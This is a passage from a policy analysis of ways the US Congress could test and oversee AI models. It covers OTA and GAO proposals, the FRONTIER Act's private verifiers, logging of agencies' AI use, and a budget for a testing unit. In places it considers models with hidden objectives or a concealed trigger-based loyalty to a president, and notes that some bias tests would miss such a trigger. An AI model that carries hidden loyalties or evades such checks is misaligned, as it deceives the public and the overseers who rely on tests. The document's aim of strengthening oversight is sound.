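**A revived Office of Technology Assessment.** Congress would only have to fund OTA to reopen it. In 2019 the House put $6 million for it into a draft spending bill, and the Senate took it out. According to Duffany, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025. That would pay for about 22 people for a year at GAO's average cost per employee, which is about $268,000 based on its 2027 budget request.

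Representative Mark Takano has also introduced a bill three times to update the office. According to MeriTalk, the most recent version would make OTA's assessments public where possible and have the office work with CRS and GAO to avoid overlap. Duffany counts 51 House cosponsors for the 2019 version, 31 for the next and 11 for the one after that. In late 2025, the bill's supporters planned to introduce it again.

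OTA would regain its subpoena power and its right to agencies' information, which would help it check what an agency said about a model. But unless Congress lifted the ban on OTA running its own test facilities, the office would probably have to pay someone else to test a model.

**A permanent GAO technology team.** The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study biotechnology's effect on national security, has drafted a bill to write GAO's existing technology team into law. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would let GAO hire AI experts outside the civil service rules and offer two-year fellowships. Any member of Congress could ask the team to evaluate a technology assessment that the president or an agency had sent to Congress. The team could also give classified briefings, but the draft gives it no right to test models.

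The bill would authorize $13.4 million a year for ten years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The commission's own summary incorrectly says that the bill itself "would appropriate" it. The amount would cover roughly half of the existing team, which has more than 100 people and would cost about $27 million a year at GAO's average cost per person. In July 2026 NSCEB was still looking for members to introduce the bill in either chamber.

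**A science adviser for Congress.** NSCEB's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser for a five-year term from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's technology team. The office would answer members' questions, help committees recruit technical staff, and lend them its own staff.

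Agencies would have to give the adviser any information the adviser requested, unless a law prohibited it. This right is broad, but the draft provides no way to enforce it and sets no budget or staff size. Either chamber could remove the adviser by a simple resolution, so an adviser who embarrassed the majority might be dismissed.

**A House technology office.** Wilson asked a House subcommittee for $1 million in fiscal year 2027 to set up a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office. Its six staff would train members and aides to use approved AI tools and help them with problems. A further $650,000, including $100,000 for CRS, would let eight of Congress's support offices each compare at least two AI products. This is the cheapest of the proposals and would help with parity of use, but the office would not examine models.

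### Audits and logs of agencies' own AI

Forethought's list of policy ideas includes giving GAO more capacity to audit how agencies use AI in national security. The list gives no cost estimate, but ten more auditors would cost about $2.7 million a year at GAO's average per staff member.

More auditors would be most useful at the Defense Department, where GAO has already studied AI purchases. They would not help much at the intelligence agencies while the 2011 directive limits what GAO can see. Congress could change this with one sentence stating that an AI model does not count as an exempt analytical technique. Forethought suggests adding provisions like this to the defense and intelligence bills that Congress passes every year.

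Forethought also wants agencies to log all their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records. Otherwise, if a contract forbids the supplier to keep data, there may be no record to request. If the law required the agency to keep the logs, its inspector general could demand them, and GAO usually could too.

Software could then search the logs and send suspicious cases to a committee or a court. False alarms would be a burden. If a department's staff had a million AI conversations a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, overseers would get 100 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, or two people's full working day. Overseers would also need to know that the agency had not switched the software off or changed what it looked for.

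Logs show what officials asked a model to do and what it did. They would be good evidence if an official had used the model to look for damaging material on a political opponent. They are weaker evidence of a model's hidden objectives, because a slanted answer can look ordinary until someone compares it with thousands of others. No bill described here would require such logs, and storing them securely would be expensive, since a complete record of how an intelligence agency uses AI would be very valuable to a spy.

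### Licensed private verifiers

The proposals furthest along in Congress would leave testing to private organizations. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations". Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one to check twice a year whether the developer was following its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough.

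In July they introduced a narrower bill with members of both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require ongoing verification only for developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new under secretary of commerce would issue the licenses.

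Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to give verifiers unredacted records and let them see its systems and question its staff, as far as their work reasonably required. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. The June draft had let developers impose reasonable "access limitations", but the Act dropped those words. It still allows security and confidentiality rules, and the verifier must describe any important limits in its report. The private verifiers would have to find their own staff and computing, so the main public cost would be licensing.

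Most of what the verifiers learned would go to the executive branch. A verifier would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer, and the public would get a redacted copy. Congress would receive yearly figures on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. It would also receive every emergency order the commerce secretary issued to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Legislators had no comparable access in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, but it would not test models.

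The FRONTIER Act does little about the danger that Dillingham and colleagues describe. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it excludes lawful federal activity. A model that quietly favored a president would usually fall outside that definition, and the under secretary, who could revoke a verifier's license, would work for that president.

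King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the licensing bill because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon go out of date. Fathom, an advocacy group that also supports licensing, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke the license of any verifier whose work fails.

Competition could also weaken oversight, since each developer would choose its own verifier and would prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and by putting their licenses at risk if a model they passed turns out to be dangerous. The second safeguard may come too late, since it takes effect after the failure. The June draft would have made verifiers immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would have given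 them less reason to be careful.

The June draft protected workers who reported AI violations to a member or committee of Congress, but Trahan's summary of the later version, the FRONTIER Act, lists no section protecting them.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor wanted the committee to take it up in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

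### What a 40-person testing unit would cost

Nobody has published a budget for a model-testing unit in GAO. A unit of 40 people, all paid the ordinary federal ceiling of $195,200, would cost roughly $10.4 million a year, including benefits that add about a third to salaries. That is close to the $10.7 million that 40 people would cost at GAO's average per employee.

The computing bill depends on how many models the unit tests. If three developers each released a major model every 110 days, the unit would have about ten models to test each year. This estimate assumes that each model gets one search for a rare fault in long tasks, with 30,000 runs, and 20 similar searches using short answers. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, the long-task search would cost $150,000 and the 20 short-answer searches would cost $30,000 in total. Doubling the sum to cover the text the model reads and a second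 model to screen the answers gives $360,000 per model tested.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 40 people at $195,200 | $7.8 million |
| Benefits | One-third of pay | $2.6 million |
| Running developers' models | Ten models at $360,000 each | $3.6 million |
| Rented AI chips for white-box work | 64 chips all year at $3 an hour each | $1.7 million |
| Secure rooms, clearances and travel | Rough guess | $2 million |
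| Outside specialists | Rough guess | $2 million |
| **Total** | | **$19.7 million** |

OTA's last budget was about $22 million, or roughly $47 million in today's money. UK AISI gets about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. So the unit would cost less than half as much as OTA did and less than a quarter as much as UK AISI.

Computing costs affect the estimate most. Four more long-task searches on each model would add $12 million a year. Congress could require developers to run the tests on their own machines at their own expense, but the developers could then watch the auditors work.

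Higher pay would raise the total less than one might expect. If 28 of the 40 were engineers and researchers earning $400,000 each, the budget would rise to about $27 million. Those salaries still wouldn't match what the richest AI companies offer, but UK AISI has recruited its technical staff with top salaries close to the federal ceiling. Government testers can evidently attract good people without matching the companies, though keeping them may be harder. The Tech FUTURES draft would free GAO from civil service rules when hiring these experts, but it includes no provision for paying them more.

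### Will Congress pay for it?

Twenty million dollars is about 2.3 percent of what GAO requested for 2027. But Congress has often been unwilling to spend even small sums on its own expertise. In 2025 a House spending bill proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 percent. Duffany reports that Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, warned that GAO would have to cut 63 percent of its staff, stop work that committees had requested, and invest less in science and technology. GAO's later budget figures suggest that the cut did not happen, but an agency under such a threat will hesitate to start anything new.

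This could change. Forethought expects Congress to take more interest in oversight when the president's opponents control it. A scandal would help more. Congress created its intelligence committees after the Church investigation, and supporters of a testing unit could have a bill ready for the next scandal. However, an office created that way might be popular only with the party that benefited from the scandal, and the other party might close it after taking control of Congress, as Republicans did with OTA in 1995.

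Partisanship is a danger for any office that tests political bias, because someone has to decide what a neutral answer looks like. At present the executive branch decides this for the models it buys, under an order that requires them to be ideologically neutral. A GAO unit could avoid some of the argument by testing for equal treatment. It could give a model the same facts about an official's misconduct a thousand times, half with a Republican's name and half with a Democrat's, and compare how severe its summaries were. Both parties could approve the questions before the test and receive the raw results on the same day. This method would catch ordinary favoritism but miss a loyalty that depended on an unknown trigger.

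Industry could influence these offices too. The Tech CONNECT draft calls for monthly briefings with contributions from "leaders in technology industries", and it lets the adviser accept unpaid staff but sets no rule on who else may pay them. Congress could require the adviser to invite critics to the same briefings and could ban staff whose salaries come from AI companies or their investors. The greater temptation for a testing unit's employees would be a future job at a company whose model they had just examined. A waiting period of a year or two would help, but it would make recruitment harder.

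The complaint that a GAO unit would duplicate CAISI will probably carry more weight as CAISI becomes more established. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The committee records a vote of 29 to 0 for what appears to be the same bill. Two federal bodies running the same tests on the same models would waste money, and developers would resent the extra work.

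An audit is meant to duplicate some work, though, and GAO could limit the duplication by taking CAISI's full results and rerunning one test in 20, chosen at random. It would concentrate its own tests on subjects that CAISI has little reason to study, such as whether a model favors the president. This would need fewer than 40 people, but it would work only if CAISI had to hand over its test materials and the developer had to supply the version of the model that CAISI tested.

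GAO also uses a duplication argument against reviving OTA. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that GAO can already meet "almost any congressional S&T [science and technology] need". His team has published nearly 40 technology assessments since 2019, as well as two-page explainers on subjects such as AI agents. That is a reasonable answer to people who want more reports, but it doesn't help a committee that wants somebody to test a model.

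Speed is a problem for all of these offices. GAO's study of AI purchases took 18 months, and a testing unit that worked at that pace would publish its findings about a model several generations too late. To keep up, the unit would have to keep a standard set of tests ready, run them within days of getting access, and publish short results before the longer analysis. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give private verifiers seven days to report that an earlier favorable assessment no longer held. GAO normally gives agencies time to comment before it publishes, and Congress might have to shorten that step for model tests.
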